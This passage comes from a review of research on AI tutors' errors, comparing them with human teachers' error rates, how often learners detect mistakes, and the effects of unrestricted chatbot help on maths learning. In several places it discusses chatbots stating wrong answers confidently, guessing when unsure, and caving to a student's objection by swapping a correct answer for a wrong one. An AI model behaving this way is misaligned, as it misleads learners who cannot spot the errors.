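Steinbach and colleagues' best-known result compares wrong feedback with no feedback, while Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with the same chatbot without them. Both results could hold for a single tutor. Its errors could make students learn much less than they would from an accurate tutor, but still more than they would with no tutor.

The errors probably also differed in how easy they were to spot. Every message in Steinbach and colleagues' 100% group was faulty, and a learner can often test a wrong step in algebra by putting the answer back into the equation. Li and colleagues wrote their errors to suit the topic, and false statements about statistics can be hard to test. Suppose a chatbot told a beginner that a sample is reliable only if it includes at least a tenth of the population. This is false but sounds sensible, and the beginner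 couldn't disprove it with a quick calculation.

Marked answers would have limited the damage in the maths experiment, because a learner who can see the right answer doesn't need to spot the error in the explanation. In the statistics course, the correct information was in the textbook, but learners had no reason to look there unless they suspected the chatbot was wrong.

Prior knowledge helped in both studies, but in different ways. In the maths experiment, learners who scored higher on the pre-test were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much the feedback helped them learn. In the statistics course, people who knew less lost more marks. Tiffany Li therefore suggests that teachers might keep chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introduce the chatbots later, for example when the class revises for a test.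 This would make a tutor much less useful, since students most need explanations of what they don't yet understand.

Neither experiment can show what rare errors do over months. In both, learners met many errors in a short time, and Steinbach and colleagues name long-term effects as a question for future research. Real tutors can be far more accurate. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 0.14% of the tutor's messages were wrong. At that rate, a student who received 40 messages a week for a 36-week school year would see about two errors. If the student had a 15% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching neither would be 72%.

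The harm from two uncaught errors a year depends on what they are. A slip in subtraction would probably do no lasting harm, while a false rule could spoil weeks of practice before a teacher noticed. When errors are rare, students have fewer to pick up from the tutor, but the long run of correct answers also gives them good reason to stop checking.

The experiments also provide little evidence about diagnostic errors, because Li and colleagues planted factual errors and Steinbach and colleagues did not compare types of error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Li and others which found that telling students a wrong answer is correct has negative effects, because students find such errors harder to detect. This fits the earlier example of praise for x = 8.

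### When learners are asked to look for errors

Learners catch far more errors when asked to judge each answer. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave 38 engineering students four physics questions, each with a short solution by GPT-5.1. Two of the solutions were wrong. The students, who had all taken or were taking a course in the subject, accepted or rejected each solution and said how confident they were.

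The learners rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time, but they also rejected the right ones 21% of the time, and on one question nearly a third of them rejected a correct solution. Most felt highly confident regardless of whether their judgement was right, so their confidence did not indicate who had spotted the errors.

A detection rate has to be read alongside the rate of false alarms, because a student who rejected every solution would catch every error but learn nothing from the tutor. False alarms also matter more as errors become rarer. If a tutor got 10 solutions in 1,000 wrong and students judged them as these students did, they would reject 9 of the 10 wrong solutions but also about 208 of the 990 right ones. Only about 4% of the solutions they rejected would be wrong, and few students would stay that suspicious for long.

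Students who used AI more often did worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.36). With 38 people and four questions, this is weak evidence, and it can't show whether using AI makes people less careful or less careful people use it more. Still, it counts against the hope that students will learn to catch errors simply by using chatbots a lot. In Li and colleagues' study, however, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. The results might differ because some familiarity teaches people that chatbots make mistakes, while heavy use makes them stop looking.

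Deutsch and Oca also cite a study of programming questions in which participants overlooked errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations over correct human answers because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional.

Primary school pupils can catch many errors too. For *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues took a Pepper robot into a school in Hatfield, England, in 2023 and had it read out maths answers by GPT-3.5. For each of 20 questions, the 77 pupils, who were in Years 3 to 5, wrote down their own answers, then heard the robot's answer and rated it on a row of five faces. Half of the robot's answers were faulty. After the pupils rated a faulty answer, the robot apologised and read out a correct one, and a researcher discussed the mistake with the class.

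Pupils rated 72% of the robot's wrong answers as wrong. Helal and colleagues also published the number of ratings of each kind, split by whether the pupil had solved the problem. The percentages below come from those counts:

| Robot's answer | Rejected by pupils who had solved the problem | Rejected by pupils who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 81% | 64% |
| Partly right, mostly a right answer with a wrong explanation | 18% | 59% |
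| Right | 4% | 44% |

Pupils who had solved the problem caught more of the wrong answers, as Helal and colleagues expected. But the bottom row affects how to interpret the 72%, because pupils who had got the problem wrong rejected 44% of the robot's right answers. Many pupils were probably just comparing the robot's answer with their own. A pupil who had written 12 would reject the robot's 15, whichever was right. Some of the errors caught by pupils who had got the problem wrong were therefore just differences between two wrong answers.

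The pupils had good reason to trust themselves over a robot that was wrong half the time. A tutor that makes many errors can therefore teach students to ignore its corrections, even when it is right. This is a serious problem because a tutor is most useful when the student is wrong.

In the middle row, pupils who had solved the problem still accepted most of the partly right answers, presumably because the final answer matched theirs, and few objected to the explanation. Gupta and colleagues found many dialogues that reached a right answer by wrong steps, and the results in the middle row suggest that even a capable student would accept such steps.

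Older pupils were no better at spotting errors than younger ones, although all the questions came from the Year 3 curriculum. The pupils could talk to each other and to their teachers, so the figures don't measure how well a child would spot errors alone. Helal and colleagues did not measure what the pupils learned.

The detection rates of 72% and 92% are upper estimates for ordinary use because learners in both studies had to judge every answer, half or nearly half of the answers were wrong, and most of the material was familiar. Li and colleagues' learners were studying something new and could decide when to check. Their 15% is a better guide to how students use a tutor for homework, although the figure would be higher for a tutor whose errors were easier to test.

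### Hedging, shorter replies and warnings

If learners miss errors because the tutor sounds confident, making it sound less confident might help. A follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested one chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply and another that gave shorter replies.

Learners adopted fewer incorrect answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues suggest making the expressions of uncertainty more credible and finding ways to keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. A learner who stops using a tutor because it sounds unsure avoids its errors, but also misses its correct explanations and may not open the textbook instead.

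If a tutor hedges every reply, students can't use the hedges to decide which replies to check. Suppose 5 of its 100 replies are wrong. If it hedges all 100, each hedged reply still has a 5% chance of being wrong. If it hedges only 10, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones, then 40% of the hedged replies are wrong, compared with about 1% of the others. Students could use those hedges to decide what to check, but the tutor would need to be fairly good at recognizing when it was wrong. The training that Kalai and colleagues describe works against this, because it rewards a model for guessing when it is unsure.

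The shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic, presumably because a gap between two steps is easier to see when there are fewer words around it. However, they did not lead learners to consult other sources more often, so they would help less with a false fact that is consistent with the rest of the reply.

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. Nagashima and colleagues tested such a warning at a secondary school in Tokyo in autumn 2025. They recruited 270 seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, and analysed data from the 252 who were present. The students practised systems of linear equations with software in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. In each of seven classes, the researchers randomly chose 12 students to see a warning that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. It appeared three times, once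 for each new method of solving the equations. The other students saw a message that only asked them to read his hints carefully.

Maddox never made a mistake. People had written all his hints in advance, so any difference between the groups came from the warning alone.

The warned students asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but did not make significantly fewer mistakes or spend significantly more time on each step. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students wanted further hints to check the earlier ones, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. They also accept that students may have asked for hints to avoid thinking. Class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test, so the study has no results on learning.

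The test shows that a one-sentence warning can change what students do, but not whether it helps them catch errors, because the test included none. A student who checks a wrong hint by asking the same tutor for another may get the same mistake, especially if the tutor makes it consistently.

Younger children may not distrust a chatbot for sounding confident or giving a wrong answer. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 children and teenagers build their own chatbots. One setting controlled whether the chatbot said something like "I'm not sure, but..." or stated its answers outright. Students aged 10 to 13 chose significantly more confident settings than those aged 14 to 18. Some of the younger students built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did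 what they were built to do. The two age groups had only 24 and 15 members, so the comparison needs repeating with more children.

Ozturk and colleagues also planted errors. When a separate model rated a child's instructions to the chatbot as vague or incoherent, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to make them fluent but false. The design gives children a reason to improve their instructions, but it would be a poor way to measure the harm from errors, because the children who wrote the weakest instructions also saw the most errors.

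### Trust after a mistake

A student who catches a tutor's error has to decide whether to believe what it says next. *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong* describes the simplest repair, in which the robot apologised and gave the correct answer. Human tutors do the same, but students may judge a human's errors differently from a machine's. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, one participant attributed an AI's grading mistake to the limits of its memory, and another attributed a grading mistake to ordinary human fallibility. These two remarks don't show what students in general think. The same paper cites a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and others in which people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it err, but trusted and relied on it more when they had an explanation for its errors.

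In Li and colleagues' first study, learners who trusted the chatbot less caught more of its errors, so an explanation that restores trust may also make students stop checking. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) raises a similar concern about apologies. In its analysis of students' ChatGPT conversations, an apology from the chatbot was the strongest predictor that a student would stay engaged. Wrong or contradictory replies predicted less engagement, but so did statements about what the chatbot could not do.

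These are correlations, and a student who is already absorbed in a problem may be more likely to point out an error and so receive an apology. But a developer who judged a tutor by how long students kept using it could easily end up with one that apologises readily and seldom admits its limits. An apology also doesn't show that the new answer is better, because a tutor may give in when a student objects to a correct answer, then apologise and replace it with a wrong one.

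## How often human teachers err and how much error is tolerated

Researchers have counted human teachers' mistakes by watching recorded lessons. One tool for this is the Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) rubric. Trained raters watch a mathematics lesson in 7.5-minute segments and score each segment for good features, such as an explanation of why a method works, and for major errors, imprecision and lack of clarity.

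Harvard's *Errors and Imprecision*, a training module for these raters, describes a major error as one that makes the viewer think "I can't believe that just happened". Examples are solving a problem incorrectly, defining an important idea incorrectly and rejecting a pupil's correct method. Imprecision is a smaller fault in wording or notation, such as writing 4 + 1 = 5 + 2 = 7, which makes 5 equal to 7. A segment lacks clarity if the rater can't tell what mathematical point the teacher was trying to make.

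Harvard's trainers write that it would be unrealistic to expect teachers to make no errors, since everyday speech is also full of small slips. Raters ignore an error if the teacher corrects it within the same segment, and they give the teacher the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. But they do count an error that the teacher reads out from a textbook, and a pupil's major error if nobody has corrected it by the end of the lesson.

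The MQI therefore measures only the errors that teachers and classes don't quickly correct. The audits of GPT-4's exam comments and LearnLM's drafts did not adjust for such corrections.

### Errors in US maths lessons

Hill, Litke and Lynch (2020), in *Learning Lessons from Instruction*, applied the rubric to 1,735 lessons by 329 teachers of fourth and fifth grade, whose pupils are about 9 to 11 years old. The lessons were recorded from 2010 to 2012 in five urban school districts on the US East Coast.

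| Problem | Example | Share of segments | Share of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major error | Solving a problem wrongly | 6% | 29% |
| Imprecise language | "Division makes numbers smaller", though 6 ÷ ½ is 12 | 16% | 50% |
| Unclear mathematics | An explanation that drifts off without making its point | 10% | 37% |

Raters found at least one of these problems in 68% of the lessons. Major errors were much rarer than the other two, appearing in about one segment for every two hours of teaching.

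Major errors clustered in some lessons, as an AI tutor's errors tend to. Lessons had 7.6 segments on average, so if major errors had fallen at random, about 37% of lessons would have contained one, but only 29% did. Some teachers also had far more problems than others. The median teacher had a problem of any kind in 10% of segments, less than the overall rate for imprecise language alone, so a minority of teachers must have raised the average.

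Even teachers near the top of the sample for overall quality made slips. Some said "vertexes" instead of "vertices" or explained fractions without mentioning that the parts must be equal. Hill and colleagues judged that these slips rarely obscured the point of the lesson.

The true rates for ordinary teaching may be higher. In four of the districts, only 55% of invited teachers agreed to take part, and teachers chose which day to be filmed. The districts were not a random sample, and three of them had invested heavily in maths teaching. Average agreement between raters was only 77%, so the percentages are approximate.

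Trainee teachers made errors at a similar rate in a much smaller study. Bieda and Voogt, in *Mathematical Errors When Teaching*, followed 14 trainees who worked in pairs and taught a total of 14 college algebra lessons. An experienced teacher educator watched every lesson and stepped in when something went wrong. The trainees made five errors, two of them in the same episode, so at most four of the 14 lessons contained an error.

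The trainees' written plans had more faults. The reviewers made 22 comments on their content. Six corrected errors and ten asked for more precise wording. One pair had written that "negative exponents create fractions", which is false when the starting number is a fraction such as ½, because (½)⁻¹ is 2. None of the faults the reviewers found came up again in class. Bieda and Voogt take this as a sign that the feedback worked, which is plausible, though with so few errors it could also be luck.

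### The missing count for human tutors

Errors in human tutors' messages would be a better comparison than errors in whole-class lessons, because an AI tutor chats with one student at a time. The LearnLM trial could have provided a count of these errors, since qualified teachers typed their own messages to pupils in some of its chats. In *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* (No More Marking), Daisy Christodoulou points out that the trial gave an error rate for the AI's drafts but not for the human tutors. She adds that there are no reliable data on how often teachers make basic errors in class, and thinks one error in every thousand "messages" is a plausible guess.

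Hill and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on that guess. Assuming each segment with a major error contains one false remark, the teachers' error rate per remark would equal LearnLM's 0.14% if they made about 43 remarks per 7.5-minute segment, or one every ten seconds. That is a reasonable pace for someone who does most of the talking, so the two rates could well be similar.

The comparison changes if errors are counted per lesson. Christodoulou assumes that a pupil might receive 50 messages from an AI tutor in a lesson, which at an error rate of 0.14% per message gives a 7% chance of at least one error. The figure for teachers was 29%, mostly because a teacher says far more in a lesson than a chatbot types to one pupil. Both comparisons are rough, because LearnLM had the answer and the pupil's misconception in its instructions and may have made more than the five errors found, while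 the raters of the teachers' lessons looked only for major errors that nobody had corrected.

### What teachers know about their own subject

Most of the US teachers presumably knew the mathematics and slipped while explaining it, but in some countries many teachers have not mastered what they teach. In *The Lost Human Capital*, Bold, Filmer and colleagues (2017) studied over 5,000 primary teachers in seven African countries: Kenya, Nigeria, Mozambique, Senegal, Tanzania, Togo and Uganda. They gave the teachers mock pupil tests to mark, partly because teachers mark work every day. Marking also resembles what an AI tutor must do when it judges a student's answer.

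Just over a third of the teachers had mastered no more than the second-grade curriculum. On average, the maths teachers' knowledge corresponded to 3.7 years of schooling, ranging from 1.9 in Togo to 5.7 in Kenya. Teachers had to answer every fourth-grade question correctly to be credited with fourth-grade knowledge. More lenient scoring raised the average across subjects to 4.5 years, which is still very low for someone teaching fourth grade.

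Bold and colleagues also estimated how much gaps in teachers' knowledge reduce pupils' learning. They compared each pupil's results in maths and language under a teacher who taught both. Family background and general ability affect both subjects, so they largely cancel out, leaving mainly the effect of the teacher knowing one subject better than the other. An increase of one SD in a teacher's knowledge raised pupils' attainment by 0.09 SD after a year, and about half of that gain lasted into the next year. They calculate that pupils would have been 0.67 to 0.84 of a school year further ahead after four years if all their teachers had mastered the lower secondary curriculum.

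This is evidence that a teacher's errors and omissions do lasting harm, but it doesn't separate their effects. A teacher who can't do long division may teach it wrongly or leave it out.

Other surveys found similar gaps. ReSEP (2022), a research group at Stellenbosch University, reports that the average sixth-grade maths teacher in South Africa scored below 60% on sixth- and seventh-grade questions in 2007. *Africa's Skill Tragedy* compares teachers in 13 African countries on the same maths question. The share who got it right ranged from 14% in Malawi to almost 50% in Kenya and Tanzania.

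These tests are more than a decade old, but they show how much the human benchmark varies. An AI tutor whose error rate would be poor for a good UK school could still be more accurate than the only teacher available to a pupil elsewhere.

### Rules for teachers and exam markers

Venkat and Spaull (2015) describe a consensus among researchers that teachers should at least have mastered the content they teach. England's Teachers' Standards likewise require secure subject knowledge, and most US states require new teachers to pass a subject test. Each state sets its own pass mark, and candidates can pass with some wrong answers. In the seven countries Bold and colleagues studied, the official minimum for primary teachers is mastery of the lower secondary curriculum, but few of the teachers tested had reached it.

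All these rules concern how well teachers know their subject, and none limits how many false statements a qualified teacher may make in a lesson. The MQI records such statements, but it is a research tool with no pass mark.

Exam marking comes closest to having a formal tolerance for error. About one in 20 of the answers that England's exam boards give an examiner has already been marked by a senior examiner, and the examiner doesn't know which. Examiners can continue if their mark is close enough to the senior examiner's "definitive" mark. Otherwise, the board may give them guidance, retrain them or stop them from marking. *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, an official guide, says boards may pass a stopped examiner's scripts to someone else. When examiners mark on paper, boards check a sample of their marking instead.

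*Marking consistency metrics*, a report for the exams regulator Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used 16.4 million double-marked answers from summer 2017 to estimate how likely candidates were to receive the definitive grade, meaning the one that the definitive marks would have given. The probability was 96% for one maths qualification but only 52% for one in English language and literature. In every subject, though, at least 95% of candidates would have been within one grade of the definitive grade. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Ofqual reports that examiners average 10 years of examining and 20 of teaching.

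Sources differ on whether such disagreements are errors. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* treats every departure from the definitive grade as a mistake, and so counts about 200,000 of one year's 811,776 A level grades as wrong. Rhead and colleagues call the comparison stringent, because two examiners can give an essay different marks for good reasons and the boards record only one of those marks. Rhead and colleagues' view is more convincing for essays, and HEPI's is more convincing for questions with one right answer.

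Reviewers found marking errors in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components they checked after the summer 2025 exams, according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors*. Schools tend to ask for a review when a mark looks wrong, so the share among all papers is probably much lower. Many of the errors would also have been too small to change a grade.

Exam boards can monitor marking errors continuously by planting answers whose correct mark they already know, and a developer could test an AI tutor in the same way. Rhead and colleagues argue that any threshold for acceptable marking should depend on the subject and the type of assessment, and that those who set it should consider both how many exams would fail to meet it and what the public would accept. AI tutors would likewise need different limits for algebra hints and essay feedback, because competent people disagree more about essays.

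### Do people forgive humans more readily?

People judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than an identical human one, according to earlier research summarised in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025). Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. If it applied to tutoring, schools and parents would reject AI tutors that were as accurate as teachers.

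The evidence from a large survey is weaker than that summary suggests. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. In one question, respondents imagined 100 offenders who would reoffend. They estimated how many a computer program would wrongly judge to be safe and gave the maximum number of such mistakes they would accept. Other questions concerned credit scores, job applicants and healthy living. For every topic except credit, half of the sample answered about a human expert instead.

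Rebitschek and colleagues found that people expected algorithms to be wrong 20% to 30% of the time but would accept only 5% to 7%. They were about as strict with human experts, with no consistent difference between the two. Tolerance differed most clearly by age. People over 29 would accept one or two more errors per 100 from a human than from an algorithm, while younger people would accept about four more from the algorithm. If the same is true of tutors, parents may want a stricter standard for AI than their children do.

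The 5% to 7% figure should not become a target for AI tutors. People may reasonably expect fewer mistakes on questions with a known answer, such as 3(x + 6) = 30, than in predictions of who will reoffend, which nobody can make with certainty.

Tolerance in the survey also depended on whom the errors would hurt. For example, people who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to accept algorithms that passed unsuitable job applicants. Students might likewise mind less when a tutor praises a wrong answer than when it rejects a right one, although the praise is probably worse for their learning. This would be a reason not to base the limit on what students say they will tolerate.

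AI tutoring has a further disadvantage in public opinion. MIT Sloan (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies with over 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI to a human only if they think it is more capable and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Many parents would say that teaching a child calls for personal treatment. Tariq and colleagues suggest that presenting an algorithm as the usual choice can offset the bias against algorithms. People could then tolerate more errors from AI tutors as the tutors become common, even if their accuracy doesn't change.

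The errors people tolerate in practice can differ from those they say they would accept. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes a randomised experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The teachers saw unfairly harsh grades for pupils' work and were less likely to correct a grade if they believed an AI system, rather than another teacher, had given it.

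Teachers were less likely to correct grading errors that disadvantaged a pupil when they believed a machine had made them, even though a teacher should notice such errors. PsyPost calls this by its usual name, automation bias, and it is the opposite of algorithm aversion. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says the team wanted to test the standard reassurance that a human will check the AI's work. The result is a warning for any school that plans to rely on teachers to catch an AI tutor's errors. But teachers don't always defer to AI, since the human tutors in the LearnLM trial rewrote almost a quarter of the drafts.

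### Reasons to hold AI tutors to a stricter standard

A teacher's misunderstanding normally affects only their own pupils, but one fault in an AI tutor can affect every pupil who uses it. In the Munich statistics exam, for instance, GPT-4 misread the same variable in 30 comments.

Repetition does not in itself increase the harm to the average pupil, however. Suppose 10,000 pupils each hear 1,000 explanations in a year and 0.1% of them are wrong. Each pupil hears one wrong explanation on average, whether 400 teachers make different mistakes or one AI tutor makes the same mistake 10,000 times. With the AI tutor, though, a whole year group may learn the same false rule, and pupils who compare notes will find that they agree. But a developer who finds the fault can fix it for everyone at once, which no one can do for 400 teachers. Repetition is therefore a better argument for constant monitoring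 and fast repair than for a lower error rate.

A stronger reason is that chatbots sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, as Dan Meyer reports in *Five Differences Between Human and AI Tutors*. He accepts that human tutors make mistakes but argues that they know their limits. When he hired a tutor to teach him web programming, she warned him on one point not to rely on her until she had checked the documentation, and on another she said that she didn't know.

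Meyer's example is one good tutor, and not every teacher knows their limits so well. Many teachers in Bold and colleagues' tests must have marked wrong sums as correct, presumably without realizing it. Meyer was also writing about ChatGPT 3.5, which made far more mistakes than current models. Still, Kalai and colleagues' account of training gives a reason why better models may keep guessing confidently when unsure. Students then tend to miss the mistakes, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, where learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. A higher error rate could be acceptable in a tutor that reliably flagged its doubtful answers, because its students would know what to check.

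Christodoulou raises another difference. When a teacher makes a mistake in class, two or three pupils look puzzled and someone puts a hand up. Even a small chance per pupil adds up. If each of 30 pupils independently had a 5% chance of spotting an error and speaking up, the class would catch 79% of errors:

1 − 0.95^30 = 0.79

A pupil alone with a chatbot would catch 5% of its errors. The real advantage of a class is smaller than this comparison suggests, because an error about a new topic may fool everyone, and shy pupils may not mention the errors they notice. The teachers in Hill and colleagues' study all had a class in front of them, and major errors still went uncorrected in 29% of lessons. The argument also applies only to classroom teaching. A private tutor with one pupil has no class to object either, and nobody demands a special error limit for private tutors for that reason.

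Responsibility is also less clear with an AI tutor. If a teacher keeps making mistakes, the head teacher can arrange training or supervision, and an exam board can stop an unreliable examiner from marking. An AI tutor may involve a company that trained the model, another that built the product and a school that chose it, and a pupil who uses it at home may not know whom to tell about a mistake. Christodoulou asks what a student who suspects a chatbot is wrong should do, and argues that the centuries-old ways of catching human errors often don't work for AI. A lower error rate would make this situation less common, but students would still need someone to report errors to who has a duty to act on them.

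### Reasons to apply the same standard

The main argument for an equal standard is that most pupils who use an AI tutor would not otherwise have a human one. A reader who replied to Meyer gave the example of a 15-year-old who wants help at 11 pm, when a human tutor is unlikely to be available, and certainly not for free or for $20 a month. The reader also objected to comparing early AI tutors with an ideal human tutor, since many real tutors multitask during sessions or lack basic tools.

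The case is even stronger where schools provide little teaching. Bold and colleagues found that teachers in the seven countries they studied were absent from class 44% of the time, and that fourth-graders received 2 hours and 46 minutes of teaching a day instead of the scheduled 5 hours and 25 minutes. A rule that banned any AI tutor less accurate than an excellent teacher would protect these pupils from some false statements but leave them with no explanations during the missing hours. Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, in which even consistently wrong feedback produced larger gains than no feedback, suggests that such a rule could do more harm than good, though one short experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

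Supporters also praise AI tutors for their patience. A chatbot will explain brackets as many times as a pupil needs, which may matter to a pupil who is embarrassed to ask. Meyer considers this patience a weakness, because a chatbot waits for the pupil to act. When the child he tutored had no homework, Meyer made up some problems, and when the child started on an unproductive approach, he stepped in early. Patience helps pupils who already want to work, so it is a reason to tolerate a chatbot's errors only when it is teaching those pupils.

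An AI tutor's availability matters because the number of errors it can make and still be worth using depends on what help the pupil would otherwise have had. The confident tone of its answers and the lack of anyone to object affect how many of those errors the pupil will believe. A school could therefore accept the same overall error rate from an AI tutor as from a teacher, but be stricter about errors a pupil cannot notice, such as false definitions or praise for a wrong answer.

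### Textbooks and pre-written software

Christodoulou argues that an AI tutor must compare well with textbooks and older tutoring software, as well as with human teachers. Textbooks and older software have error rates at or close to zero, especially from the second edition on, so even an error rate of 0.14% is poor by comparison. Christodoulou estimates that a pupil who used a tutor with that error rate in every maths lesson would see about 12 errors a year, enough to make pupils doubt it when it was right.

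Fixed text has few errors partly because it does less. A textbook, for example, doesn't assess students' answers, so it can't make mistakes in assessing them. Older software does check answers, but it has only general hints for mistakes its developers did not foresee.

In the LearnLM trial, pupils learned less from pre-written hints than from chats with the supervised AI, even though the hints, which Christodoulou compares to a textbook or older software, were presumably almost free of error.

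It is fair to demand near-zero error from the parts of an AI tutor that could be written in advance. Definitions, worked solutions and answer keys are the same for every student, so a developer who has a model generate them each time accepts errors that an editor could have removed. Replies to a student's own reasoning can't be written in advance, so human teachers are a better benchmark for them than near-zero error.

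## Experiments in which students had unrestricted help

An AI tutor can be as accurate as a textbook and still do work that students needed to do themselves. Researchers have tested this risk by giving learners unrestricted help, meaning a chatbot that gives full answers on request, and then testing them without it. Learners who had used the chatbot did worse on the test than those who never had it in some experiments, and better in others.

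### A maths experiment in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the Turkish high school experiment mentioned earlier. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the full design.

Nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic and solved an example or two on the board. Pupils then practised on problems their teachers had written, and finally sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem tested the same concept as one of the practice problems, so pupils who had understood the practice could apply it within the hour.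 The practice and the exam both counted towards final grades.

The school places pupils in ordinary classes at random, and Bastani and colleagues assigned each class to one kind of help for the practice period. Control classes had their textbook and notes. A second group had laptops with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT's. The third group had GPT Tutor, which looked the same and also used GPT-4 but had different hidden instructions.

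One 11th-grade problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base's instructions contained the problem and told GPT-4 to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer would normally get it. GPT Tutor's instructions told GPT-4 never to give the full solution and to ask first what the student had tried. They also contained the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the solution steps, and teachers' notes on likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

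Independent graders marked the work. The table gives the control classes' average scores out of 100, and for the other classes adds the estimated effect of each chatbot:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with the control classes, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control classes, and the GPT Tutor group scored nearly the same.

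The 17% loss is 5.4 points out of 100, or just under 0.2 SD, which would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 1 to 10 points. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from 3 points worse than the control classes to 2 points better. Pupils with GPT Tutor therefore avoided the loss, but they did not do noticeably better than the control classes in the exam, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. Later trials have tested other hint-only designs.

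Pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" All but a small share of GPT Base conversations included a request for the answer or a message that simply repeated the question. Pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, especially in later sessions, and spent 13% more time with it. Many of them learned to offer an attempt or ask for help instead of asking for the answer. But asking GPT Tutor for the answer rarely worked, so pupils had little reason to keep doing it, and their longer conversations are not in themselves evidence of learning.

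Pupils also misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those with GPT Base did worse in the exam than the control classes but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor did no better than the control classes but thought they had done significantly better.

Both chatbots narrowed the spread of practice scores, which suggests that they helped the weakest pupils most during practice. The spread of exam scores did not narrow, so teachers who saw only the practice work could also have wrongly concluded that these pupils were catching up.

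### Wrong answers or ready-made answers

GPT Base gave away answers, and many of them were wrong. Bastani and colleagues measured how many by typing "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, in a new conversation each time. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8%. GPT Tutor rarely made mistakes because it had the solutions.

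The two chatbots therefore differed in accuracy as well as in hinting. Pupils with GPT Base could have lost marks in the exam because they learned wrong methods, or because they copied answers and learned no method.

Bastani and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using the large differences in GPT-4's error rate between problems. If its errors misled pupils, the pupils should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 usually got wrong.

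GPT-4's errors affected the practice scores. On problems that GPT-4 always solved, GPT Base raised scores by an estimated 36 points and GPT Tutor by 34. On problems where GPT-4 always used a wrong method, pupils with GPT Base did about 9 points worse than the control classes. GPT Tutor's large overall lead in practice scores therefore came from having the right answers.

The effect of wrong methods almost disappeared in the exam. Pupils with GPT Base lost an estimated 3 more points (margin of error ±8) on an exam problem if GPT-4 always used a wrong method on the practice version. Most pupils seem not to have learned the wrong methods they had handed in.

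High school pupils know arithmetic fairly well, so anyone who read GPT-4's working should have caught a multiplication error more easily than a wrong method. But arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did. Bastani and colleagues conclude, partly from this evidence, that pupils copied answers without reading the working, and that this use of the chatbot as a "crutch" was the main reason they did worse in the exam.

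The evidence that pupils copied is strong, but it is less certain that copying caused the whole loss. On problems GPT-4 always solved, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 points, and the margin of error runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 2. Wrong methods cost an estimated 2.9 points on problems where GPT-4 always used them, and arithmetic errors cost 9.9 points on the same basis. Multiplying these costs by how often each error occurred gives almost exactly the loss observed:

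3.5 + (0.42 × 2.9) + (0.08 × 9.9) = 5.5

Taken at face value, the three estimates mean that errors caused about a third of the loss and the rest would have remained if every answer had been right. None is precise enough to rule out a very different split.

The effect of hinting is easier to judge on the problems GPT-4 always solved, because both groups then had accurate help. On the matching exam problems, pupils who had used GPT Base scored about 6 points lower than pupils who had used GPT Tutor. If wrong methods were the main cause of this gap, it should have been larger on problems where GPT-4 always used a wrong method, but it was under 1 point there. The gap did grow with arithmetic errors, which is consistent with those errors contributing to it. Bastani and colleagues do not report a margin of error for these gaps, and GPT Tutor also had the teachers' notes on common mistakes, which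 may have helped its pupils in ways other than hinting.

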